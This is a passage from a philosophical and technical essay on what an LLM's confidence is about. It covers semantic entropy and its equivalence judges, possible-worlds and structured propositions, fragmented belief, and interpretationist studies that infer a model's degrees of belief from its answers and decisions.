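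Kuhn and colleagues report that this caused no noticeable trouble, since most of the verdicts they inspected looked clear-cut. That is plausible for short trivia answers. The program can remove the dependence on order by merging all answers connected by a chain of matches, as *HEDGE* (2025) does for questions about images. This would give 0.80 in every row. But a long chain can join answers that no one would consider equivalent, and a single mistaken match can merge two large classes.

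Matching can be intransitive even when the judge makes no mistakes. For claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, on which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. On this test, "1912" matches both "April 1912" and "May 1912", but those two don't match each other because they are contradictory.

### The choice of grain

How finely to divide meanings is also a choice. Farquhar and colleagues report a case very like the *Titanic* one. They asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the sampled answers included "1 October 1998" and "1998". Strict entailment put the full date and the year into different classes, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as a probable confabulation. String entropy did not flag it. Farquhar and colleagues comment that the difference was probably irrelevant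 in this context.

On the *Titanic* counts, the paper's strict test gives an entropy of 1.45, and its looser test gives 0.64. Each test was reasonable for its task. The looser one suited the biographies partly because the judge used for them tended to miss some real matches.

Grain also affects what the classes measure. Entropy treats the classes as competing answers, which is correct for "1912" and "1915" but not for "1912" and "April 1912", which can both be true. The strict share of 0.42 leaves out the 38 more detailed answers, so it is a poor measure of the model's confidence that the ship sank in 1912.

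### Meaning and background knowledge

W. V. Quine raised a more general doubt about sameness of meaning in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He argued that attempts to explain synonymy rely on equally unclear notions, and that no sharp line separates what is true because of meaning from what is true because of the facts. Two-way entailment seems to avoid the first problem by replacing synonymy with inference, but the second remains because what a person can infer from a sentence depends on what else they may assume.

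Suppose one answer to the question about the *Titanic* is "1912" and another is "the year Woodrow Wilson was first elected president". A judge can infer each from the other only by using knowledge of American history, because the meanings of the words aren't enough. Merging the two answers is reasonable for a user who wants the date, but it could be a mistake for a researcher who wants to know what the model believes. The model might wrongly believe that Wilson was first elected in 1908. Its two answers would then express different beliefs about the *Titanic*, and a judge that merged them based on its own knowledge would hide the difference.

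Quine's argument doesn't make "1912" and "In 1912" a hard case. Kuhn and colleagues accept that theories of meaning are contested, but say that many of the disputes can be set aside for a specific model and use. That is fair when the aim is to catch errors. It is less satisfactory for a view about what confidence attaches to, because that view needs a source for the boundaries between meanings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, makes the related point that activations and token probabilities come from the model itself, but a distribution over meanings also requires a rule from outside the model for when two answers mean the same thing.

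### Errors by the judge

The judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes affect the confidence score. If it separates answers that mean the same thing, the model being tested looks less confident than it is, and if it groups answers with different meanings, that model looks more confident than it is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites an audit in which such judges clustered short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. The most common error was putting long-winded refusals to answer in separate clusters.

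Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 verdicts on trivia answers by hand and found 92.7% accuracy. Errors can still add up, because one question needs several verdicts. Putting ten equivalent answers into one class takes nine correct matches. If errors were independent, a judge with 92.7% accuracy would get all nine right only about half the time. Real errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so a typical question would be less likely to contain an error than this suggests. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, accuracy fell to 61%.

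Pooling answers by meaning can do worse than comparing strings if the model that judges equivalence is weak. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of lightly cleaned text with a small entailment model on two sets of short factual questions. AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement between answers, though this result applies to only one small judge.

Entailment judges fail more seriously on computer code. In *Functional Entropy*, an entailment model put nearly all the sampled programs for a task into one class, and semantic entropy performed close to chance. Grouping programs by functional equivalence worked much better, especially for Python and SQL. Both methods used the same entropy formula, so the difference came entirely from the criterion for grouping programs.

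Knowing how often a judge errs doesn't always make its errors easy to correct. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, studied a mathematical model with three possible meanings, in which the judge declares answers with meanings a and b equivalent with probability

q + Δ·M_ab

The table M allows false matches to be more common for close meanings than for distant ones, and Δ sets how strongly the verdicts depend on meaning. If researchers could observe the meanings directly, the squared error of their estimate would shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of answers n grew. When Δ is small relative to n, the error shrinks much more slowly. If Δ falls fast enough as n grows, no method reliably approaches the true entropy, even if the researchers know q, Δ and M exactly. This is a worst-case result about weak judges, and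 estimation works much better with a good judge and short answers.

### Degrees of similarity

One way to avoid drawing boundaries between classes is to use degrees of similarity instead. Liang and colleagues sort existing methods by how much they assume. Clustering methods require a yes-or-no relation that is symmetric and transitive. Graph methods don't require transitivity and allow degrees of similarity. Embedding methods place answers at distances from one another.

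*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) is a well-known graded method. It represents the similarities between answers as a matrix, scaled so that the diagonal sums to 1, and calculates

KLE = −Σ λ_i log λ_i

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix. For two equally weighted answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers are identical in meaning, s is 1 and the entropy is 0. If they are unrelated, s is 0 and the entropy is 0.69, the same as for two separate classes. If "1912" and "April 1912" have a similarity of 0.8, the entropy is 0.33, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether they are the same answer.

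This works well for measuring spread, and the results with GPT-5.4 suggest that it can preserve information that is lost when answers are sorted into classes. It is less useful for identifying the proposition that a confidence number attaches to. An entropy of 0.33 measures how spread out the answers are, not how confident the model is that the *Titanic* sank in 1912 or any other year. Weighting each answer by its similarity to "1912" and adding up the results wouldn't give that confidence either. "1911" may be very similar to "1912" by many measures, so its share would count in favour of a claim it contradicts.

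### Stating the partition, or taking it from the question

Researchers can also keep the classes and state how they drew them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that the reliability of methods that group answers depends on how researchers define the thing being predicted. Researchers could report 0.42 for strict paraphrase and 0.80 for the year, along with the judge and its instructions, so that readers could see why two studies of one model disagree. This would take little work and remove much confusion, but we still wouldn't know which of the two numbers, if either, is a credence.

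The question often gives a reason to prefer one partition. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define two strings as equivalent if they express the same answer to the question. By this standard, "Edison" and "Thomas Edison" are the same answer to a question about who invented something, although the surname alone could refer to many people. "1912" and "15 April 1912" are also the same answer to "In what year did the *Titanic* sink?", so grouping by year is correct and the choice of grain is no longer arbitrary.

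"When did the *Titanic* sink?" is harder, because how specific the answer should be depends on the purpose of the person asking. A quiz contestant may need only the year and a historian may need the hour, and a judge that sees only the question has to guess that purpose. The larger difficulty for the second view is that the classes now change with the question. If the 100 answers had been replies to the question about the year, the same strings would have given 1912 a score of 0.80 instead of 0.42. That is acceptable if the score describes how a model answers a particular question, but a credence that the ship sank in 1912 should be the same whichever of the two questions someone asked.

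## Third view: confidence attaches to truth conditions and what they entail

A model's confidence that the *Titanic* sank in 1912 shouldn't depend on whether someone asked for the year or the date. The third view meets this requirement by attaching confidence to truth conditions, so every answer that entails a claim counts towards the model's confidence in that claim. The view needs an account of what each answer entails, but not a test of whether two answers are paraphrases.

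### Propositions as sets of possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The *Titanic* sinks on 15 April 1912 in some worlds, in 1911 in others, and never in others. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the idea that a set of such worlds can capture what someone believes. An agent with degrees of belief spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds, and its credence in a proposition is the weight on the worlds where that proposition is true. Here is one way a model might distribute its weight, with invented numbers:

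| Worlds in which the ship sank | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| on 15 April 1912 | 0.60 |
| on another day in April 1912 | 0.08 |
| in another month of 1912 | 0.12 |
| in 1911 | 0.12 |
| in 1915 | 0.08 |

The model's credence is 0.60 for the day, 0.68 for the month and 0.80 for the year. The 100 earlier answers are compatible with these values but don't establish them.

One reason to accept this view is that mathematicians standardly define probability over sets of possibilities, so the laws of probability apply to these propositions without further rules. Another is that it does not tie belief to any particular language. Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, describes a man in a room full of mirrors who seems to see hundreds of red balls but knows that there are only three. Without speaking, he wonders whether *that* ball on his left is the same as *that* ball on his right, and reasonably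 has a credence of about one third, even though he has no sentence for it to attach to. Similarly, Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that creatures with very different minds might still share a piece of information. Two language models with different vocabularies are a modest example, since they can split the same sentence into different tokens.

### The rule linking entailment and credence

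If P entails Q, every world where P is true is also a world where Q is true. The Q-worlds are then the P-worlds plus any worlds where Q is true and P is false. Weights can't be negative, so:

cr(Q) = cr(P) + cr(Q and not P) ≥ cr(P)

If P and Q entail each other, they are true in the same worlds and must have the same credence. The two answers in the earlier Woodrow Wilson example don't entail each other, because there are worlds where he first won the presidency in another year. A model can therefore have different credences in them.

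The rule also gives every believer an unlimited number of beliefs. In his work on interpretability, Chalmers remarks that a system that believes P is arguably disposed to believe "P or Q" for every Q, so a complete list of its beliefs would be infinite. He suggests listing only the judgments that are active at a given time, or searching for those that meet some criterion. On the possible-worlds view, the infinity isn't a problem, because a model doesn't have to store a sentence to have a credence in what it says. A model with a credence of 0.80 that the ship sank in 1912 has a credence of at least 0.80 that "the ship sank in 1912 or the Moon is made of cheese", because the second claim is true in every world where the first is.

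A single distribution of weight over worlds cannot give P more weight than something P entails. If a model's score for P is higher than its score for something P entails, as some later experiments find, then one of the scores is not a credence, or the model has more than one distribution.

### Entailment in the statistics of text

Base models learn from text alone, and it may seem that strings of words could never reveal which claims are true in which worlds. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that under certain assumptions they could. They start with an unrealistic writer who picks sentences at random from those that are true in the world as the writer believes it to be. For this writer, x entails y exactly when

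p(xy) = p(xx)

In other words, after writing x, the writer is just as likely to write y as to repeat x.

Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, in which the ship sank in April 1912, in another month of 1912, or in 1911. The writer knows only three sentences: "It sank in April 1912" (x), "It sank in 1912" (y) and "It sank before 1920". All three are true in the first world, two in the second and one in the third. The sequence xy can occur only in the first world, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.037. The sequence xx has the same probability, so x entails y. But y doesn't entail x, because yx has a probability of 0.037 and yy has 0.120. The difference arises because a writer in the second world can repeat y but can't truthfully write x.

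The main theorem concerns more realistic writers, who try to be informative and brief. The probability of a text z in a world w is proportional to

exp(α·I(z; w) − c(z))

where I is how much the text tells a reader about w, c is the cost of writing it, and α is a positive number that sets how much informativeness matters. For these writers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

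Here "end" means that the writer stops. If x entails y, adding y gives the reader no new information, so the choice between adding it and stopping depends only on the effort each takes. The same is true of writing y twice in a row.

The proof assumes that writers say what they believe and that readers absorb everything they read, so repetition is worthless. Real writers often repeat themselves in case a reader misses something. The proof also applies to an ideal model, with exactly the right probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test using counts from a body of text would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word claims, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3. Ten-word claims would take ten million times as much. A trained network might do better by generalising, but the test depends on the probability of a sentence followed by its own repetition, and such repetition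 is so rare in real text that training does little to make the network's estimate accurate.

They tested the idea on artificial text with three worlds and seven basic utterances, using up to 10 million training texts. A simple model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two, distinguished entailed pairs from other pairs better than raw counts did. In a follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied a similar test to neural language models and natural sentences. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. They argue that people's writing is more redundant than the original theory assumed.

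This work weakens the objection that text contains no information about truth conditions. It also suggests that we could in principle use a model's own probabilities to determine which answers are equivalent, whereas semantic entropy relies on an outside judge. But a model whose probabilities encode that P entails Q could still be more confident of P than of Q. The theorem is about which relations between sentences we can recover from text, and it doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence follows the rule about credence.

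### Logical omniscience

The number 4,187 equals 53 × 79. This is true in every possible world, so on the possible-worlds view everyone has a credence of 1 in it and a credence of 0 that 4,187 is prime. But most people who haven't tried to factor the number would be unsure whether it is prime. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two versions of this problem. The view wrongly implies that ordinary thinkers have logical omniscience, which is knowing every necessary truth, and deductive omniscience, which is knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs.

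The assumption of logical omniscience leads to bad advice. In Elga and Rayo (2021), *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Professor Moriarty threatens to set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note nearby. It is obviously reasonable for him to look, but standard decision theory advises against it. The theory treats him as already certain of the solution, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

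One response is to require people to respect only *obvious* entailments. Nobody who understands the word "and" should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show that this doesn't work for an agent with a single set of credences. Take a long proof in which each line obviously entails the next:

cr(A₁) ≤ cr(A₂) ≤ … ≤ cr(Aₙ)

It follows that cr(A₁) ≤ cr(Aₙ), even if it is far from obvious that the first line entails the last. Tolerating small violations would weaken this result, since a tolerance of 0.01 per step would let credence fall by 0.50 over fifty steps. We would also have to say how large a violation to allow at a plainly valid step, and any answer seems arbitrary.

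Stalnaker responds that apparent ignorance of mathematics is often ignorance about words. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz illustrates this with someone who can feel that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The two temperatures are the same, but the person doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Similarly, someone unsure about 4,187 might be unsure whether "53 × 79" and "4,187" name the same number, which is a contingent fact about notation.

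This reply covers some cases, but Schwarz thinks it misses the hardest ones. When a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate two moves later, a friend can explain the mistake by listing moves the player already knew were legal. The explanation teaches the player nothing new about chess or about words. The player had the information but failed to put it together. Schwarz is equally doubtful of theories that add impossible worlds, where the blunder is somehow safe. Such a world is hard to describe, and the player failed to access information rather than believing in a strange situation. Language models often seem to be in a similar position, since writing out intermediate steps can greatly improve their answers to reasoning problems.

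### Frege's puzzle and changes in credence

A different problem arises when someone knows one thing under two names. In Gottlob Frege's example, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, yet someone can discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus but not that Hesperus is Hesperus. Chalmers turns this puzzle into an argument about credences against referentialism, the view that a name contributes only its bearer to the object of a belief, so that two names for one person give the same proposition.

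Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has a certain trait, and that 1 in 10 people with it have schizophrenia. He also knows that the rate is 9 in 10 among people who have a second trait as well. So his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is 0.1, and it is 0.9 on the supposition that Jekyll has the second trait. Then he sees that Mr Hyde has the second trait. Jekyll is Hyde, but Utterson has no idea of this. Bayesian updating says that after learning E, a person's credence in H should become their earlier credence in H given E:

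cr_new(H) = cr_old(H | E)

If "Hyde has the second trait" and "Jekyll has the second trait" are the same proposition, Utterson has just learned that Jekyll has it. He should therefore raise his credence to 0.9, which would be absurd.

Chalmers's other case shows ordinary updating working well when we keep the names apart. In the 1980s someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote witty letters to newspapers in California. Suppose that the scholar Don Foster thought it equally likely that the author was the poet Tom Hawkins or the novelist Thomas Pynchon. He then found textual evidence with a probability of 0.99 if it was Hawkins and 0.01 if it was Pynchon. His credence in Hawkins should rise from 0.5 to

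(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

If Tinasky was Hawkins, referentialism makes "Tinasky is Hawkins" the same proposition as "Tinasky is Tinasky". Foster would have been certain of it from the start and could not have learned anything from the evidence.

A referentialist might treat knowledge of all true identities as another harmless idealisation, like logical omniscience. Chalmers replies that Foster and Utterson make no mistake in reasoning, and that a perfect logician with the same evidence would be just as unsure. Requiring this knowledge would also leave nothing to be uncertain about. We could use "Fred" to name the truth value of any statement, and anyone who knew all true identities would know whether Fred is truth or falsehood, and so whether the statement is true.

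His own solution keeps sets of possibilities but matches them to sentences differently. If Foster accepted a full description of a world in which the letters came from the poet, he would conclude that Tinasky is Hawkins. If he accepted one in which they came from the novelist, he would conclude that Tinasky is not Hawkins. The proposition he was half confident in is the set of worlds of the first kind. (Each world also has a marked person and time, so that beliefs such as "I am hungry" have content.) The rule about entailment still holds, since these are still sets. The problem of 4,187 also remains, because a perfect reasoner would accept its factorisation given any description.

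### Pierre and the two names for London

Saul Kripke's 1979 puzzle about Pierre raises the same difficulty across two languages. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a beautiful city called "Londres" and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and sincerely says "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that London is Londres. Sider's *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* sets out the two principles behind the puzzle. The first is that a normal speaker who sincerely and reflectively agrees to a sentence believes the proposition it expresses. The second is that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, even though he is an excellent logician and has made no logical error.

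Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, blames a third assumption, that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" reports a belief in the very proposition that "London is pretty" expresses. He describes a world where Bristol became beautiful and took the name "Londer", which the French turned into "Londres", while London decayed into slums. Everything Pierre has heard and seen would be the same in that world. If someone proved to him that he lived there, he would not have to give up any of his beliefs. But the proposition that London is pretty is false in that world, so Pierre never believed it. He believed roughly that the city he had heard of under the name "Londres" was pretty.

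Lewis therefore separates the question of what the objects of belief are from the question of how the words after "believes that" pick them out. The puzzle refutes a simple answer to the second question, but not the idea that beliefs correspond to sets of worlds. The distinction matters for research on language models because a researcher's sentence about a city, a ship or a film may only roughly identify what the model's credence is about.

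Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn’t He?*, defends the opposite position, that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. To avoid the conclusion that Pierre is irrational, Salmón adds guises, or ways of taking a proposition. To believe a proposition is to assent to it under at least one guise, so a person can believe it and still reject it or suspend judgment under another. Applied to credences, this means that one proposition can have a credence of 0.9 under one guise and 0.2 under another. Chalmers objects that Bayesian theory doesn't specify how credences under different guises should affect one another. If we instead assign credences to pairs of guise and proposition, the objects of credence are no longer referential.

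Pierre's excuse is that he doesn't know "Londres" and "London" name the same city. A model that reliably translates "Londres" as "London" has that information, so if its credence differed between the French and English versions of a question, we would need another explanation.

### Structured and Fregean propositions

Structured propositions have parts and an order, as sentences do. On Bertrand Russell's version, the parts of the proposition that London is pretty are the city itself and the property of being pretty. On a Fregean version, the parts are ways of thinking about the city and the property, so two names for one city can contribute different parts. Both divide claims more finely than sets of worlds do, and both usually divide them less finely than strings:

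| Claims | Same meaning? | Same Fregean proposition? | Same Russellian proposition? | Same set of worlds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It sank in 1912" / "In 1912, it sank" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Tinasky is a poet" / "Hawkins is a poet" | no | no | yes | yes |
| "4,187 = 53 × 79" / "1 + 1 = 2" | no | no | no | yes |
| "It rained and it snowed" / "It snowed and it rained" | yes | no | no | yes |

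The last column matches names to worlds by what they refer to, and Chalmers's alternative would change its second entry to "no". The final row shows that structured propositions aren't strictly between paraphrase classes and sets of worlds, because they can separate claims that most people would call paraphrases. The third row shows an odd consequence of semantic entropy's two-way entailment test, which, taken literally, puts every mathematical truth into one class. The test works in practice only because the judge detects some entailments and misses others.

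Chalmers combines the two versions in "enriched propositions", which pair each way of thinking with the thing it is about. Including the thing itself helps connect credence to objective chance, since the chance that a radium atom will decay doesn't depend on how anyone thinks of the atom.

With finer propositions, a person can have a credence of 0.5 that 4,187 is prime, but the entailment rule no longer holds automatically. Each structured proposition still determines a set of worlds, so entailment is still defined, but an agent can be more confident of P than of Q even when P entails Q. The rule becomes a standard that a good reasoner meets. Someone who defends treating propositions as sets of worlds to avoid this result has to explain incoherent behaviour in some other way.

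### Beliefs stored in fragments

The leading explanation is that beliefs are divided into fragments, each of them coherent, and that the task determines which fragment guides behaviour. Elga and Rayo trace the idea to Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) and Stalnaker's work of 1984. In *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), Egan presents it as a research programme about information that is available for some purposes but not others.

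For example, almost every English speaker knows how to spell "dreamt", but many can't think of an English word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo also describe Jack, who can say where Beatrice Ogden lives when he hears her name but can't name the person in apartment 23-H. To describe Jack accurately, we have to say what he can use the information for. Asking only whether he believes that Ogden lives there isn't helpful.

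Language models can show similar patterns. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

Elga and Rayo represent such an agent with an access table, which lists a coherent set of credences for each kind of situation. The agent should choose whatever has the highest expected value according to the row for its current situation. A table for a model might include these invented rows:

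| Situation | Credence that the ship sank in April 1912 | Credence that it sank in 1912 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering a history question | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Planning a sea voyage set in 1913 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Each row satisfies the entailment rule. But a researcher who measured confidence in the April claim with a history question and confidence in the year claim during the planning task would get 0.68 and 0.45, which would appear to violate the rule.

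Thinking can bring fragments together. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance, and at first he thinks it has a fair chance of being true. He then works through its parts. At each step he attends to a few short sentences, notices how "and", "or" and "not" connect them, and updates every row of his table. By the end, the sentence has a probability of 0 in every row, and he declines the bet.

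This works only if some coarse worlds are strange. Before he thinks it through, Watson gives weight to worlds in which "and" and "or" don't follow their usual rules for the longer sentences. The contradiction is true in no world, so his uncertainty is formally about language. Elga and Rayo answer that beliefs are features of the whole table, and that a low probability in one row doesn't mean Watson doubts how "and" works. People who weren't convinced by Stalnaker's appeal to words may not be convinced by this either.

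### What fragmentation can't excuse

A theory that allows separate fragments could explain away any inconsistency by adding another fragment. If every prompt had its own fragment, the third view would assign a separate set of credences to each prompt. It would then do little more than list the model's answers to particular strings, so it would differ from the first view only in its terms.

Elga and Rayo say that the situations in an access table must be narrow enough to capture what the agent is disposed to do, but broad enough to give a systematic description. Predicting a model's answers to a thousand questions explains something if it takes three fragments, but not if it takes a thousand. This standard is sensible, but it includes no formula for how much an additional fragment must improve accuracy.

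Elga and Rayo also require coherence within each situation, at least among the sentences the agent is attending to. If a model is attending to both P and Q, and P obviously entails Q, fragmentation doesn't excuse giving P a higher probability than Q. Even this requirement may be too strict. Someone drawing a card who gives an ace a probability of 4/52, a heart 13/52 and the ace of hearts 1/52 must give "an ace or a heart" exactly 16/52, but we wouldn't normally call a person irrational for getting that sum slightly wrong. It also isn't obvious what counts as attention in a language model. A natural choice is to say that the model attends to the claims in its prompt, but putting two claims into one prompt creates a new situation. Coherent answers there would show that the model can combine the information, but they wouldn't show that separate fragments caused the earlier conflict.

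Some inconsistencies can be explained without fragments. A historian can believe every statement in her book while also believing that the book contains a mistake. This is the preface paradox. If the book makes 300 independent statements and she has a credence of 0.99 in each, coherence requires a credence of only about 0.05 that they are all true. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that the historian's rational beliefs aren't inconsistent even when described without numbers.

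The most serious criticism is that fragments explain nothing. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, imagines a man who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west and that the streets are parallel. Sometimes the first two beliefs guide the directions he gives, and sometimes the third does. Saying that different fragments are active at different times adds nothing if "active" only means "guiding what he does". To predict his directions, we would need to know what triggers each belief, and once we knew that, we could drop the fragments. Schwarz is more sympathetic but thinks current models are too crude. People can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, and a fixed set of compartments doesn't explain why.

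Norby's objection is fair when a researcher introduces a fragment after the fact to explain a single conflict. It is weaker when the researcher predicts which prompts will draw on the same fragment and then tests that prediction on new questions. For the edited model, one could predict that it will place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when a prompt mentions the tower, but not when a prompt starts from Rome. A successful prediction would show that the division is systematic, whatever produces it inside the network.

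Norby also points out that acting as if something were true in some situations isn't enough for belief. A man who hears "the man with the gold tooth stole my hat" may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, even though he knows the tooth isn't gold. A language model that writes a story in which the *Titanic* sank in 1915 does much the same. A table of situations and credences doesn't distinguish a fragment containing a false belief from one containing a pretence.

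## Fourth view: behaviour as a whole fixes the proposition

Suppose a model writes a story in which the *Titanic* sank in 1915, but gives the date as 1912 when it answers a history question or draws up a timeline of shipping disasters. The simplest explanation is that it believes the ship sank in 1912 and was following a request for fiction. On the fourth view, a model has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour. Because the explanation has to cover everything the model does, no single prompt can reveal what its confidence is about.

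Interpretationism, the philosophical source of this view, comes in several versions. In 1973, Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's language or beliefs and has to work out both from the speaker's behaviour. Lewis replied in 1974 by asking how we could work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of Karl, whom we know only as a physical system. Chalmers points out that Lewis's interpreter, unlike Davidson's, can use facts about what happens inside the person being interpreted. In Dennett's version, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

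Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, because neither predicts anything alone. Someone who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Bets show how the two combine. An agent that cares only about points, and can gain g points if a claim is true or lose l points if it is false, should accept when

p·g > (1 − p)·l, or p > l / (g + l)

The 100 answers about the *Titanic* left the model's credence in April 1912 between 0.38 and 0.80. If the model accepts a bet on that claim that risks 2 points to gain 1, but rejects one that risks 3 to gain 1, its credence is between 0.67 and 0.75. This assumes that its only goal is to score points.

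### The case for applying this to language models

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) says that a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires should make predictions that are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. We can't explain an apple's fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants something. We can predict the replies and mistakes of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, better by treating it as a lookup table than by appealing to the beliefs it may seem to have.

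Language models do better on these criteria. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain these answers by the network's weights and training data, but it is much easier to predict them by assuming that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would not explain them, and if all its answers were like that, interpretationists would say that it has no beliefs.

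Lederman and Mahowald also argue from invented names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe their life. It described "Marion Starlight", a participant in the French Revolution whose life matched Robespierre's. The name can't have got this reference from the training data, where nobody used it for Robespierre. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone, so the example is some evidence that the model has intentions. People who deny that it has intentions need another theory of how names get their reference, or have to say that the new name refers to nobody.

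Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They find it natural to describe a coding agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and a plan for doing so. But they consider the evidence inconclusive, because the user supplies the goal, the agent may remember nothing from earlier sessions, and its behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions with no unified set of desires behind it.

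The most serious objection, in their view, is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One possible reply is that each session creates a different agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve that goal. If the second reply is right, the model's statements are weaker evidence of what it believes.

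### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models actually helps to predict what they do. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Medicine:** Each case was the profile of a patient from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf:** In this game, players try to work out through discussion which of them are secretly werewolves. Each case was part of a game between language models, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf.
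- **Social science:** Each case described a survey experiment, and the unknown was whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how probable the event was, as a number, a choice between five ranges or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under stated conditions, using three framings with four versions each. One version of each framing for the kidney cases was:

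| Framing | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

An agent that maximises its expected payoff would act at the same probability in all three. The other versions had thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

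Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted the formula

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β·logit(z)

where logit(z) is log(z / (1 − z)) and β is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. For example, with α = 1.39 and β = 2, the model would recommend screening 20% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% when z is 0.33 and 80% when z is 0.5. The values of α and β could differ between prompts but not between cases. To give z the scale of a probability, they assumed that the number a model states equals z on average.

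After fitting the formulas on some cases, they inferred z for new cases from the three probability judgments alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgments. Their main measure was concordance, a generalisation of AUROC that gives the share of pairs of cases the predictions rank correctly. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models, and z explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in those models' answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing a second hidden number, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

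Fitting α and β separately for each prompt could conceal some inconsistency, since a model that was unusually unlikely to bet would get a different α for bets. Smolin and Wilder therefore predicted decisions in a framing and a domain left out of the fitting. The predictions remained highly accurate for the best models but got considerably worse for weaker ones.

The strongest models also came close to following the stated thresholds in every framing. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. Their choices still varied with z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief that don't work quite like probabilities.

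In practice, asking a model for a probability works well. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

### What the experiment takes for granted

These results are difficult to explain if confidence attaches only to strings. On that view, each prompt is a separate question about text, so we have no reason to expect a single number to explain all the answers. A defender could say that the training text contains the same regularities, but a belief about the patient is a much simpler explanation.

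However, Smolin and Wilder chose the proposition in advance and varied only the task. Every kidney prompt names "chronic kidney disease (CKD)", and the game prompts name the same player and use the word "Werewolf". A stable z could therefore reflect confidence in a claim under one wording, in everything that means the same, or in a truth condition and what it entails. A model could have a different degree of belief about "long-term loss of kidney function" than about "CKD" and still get a perfect score.

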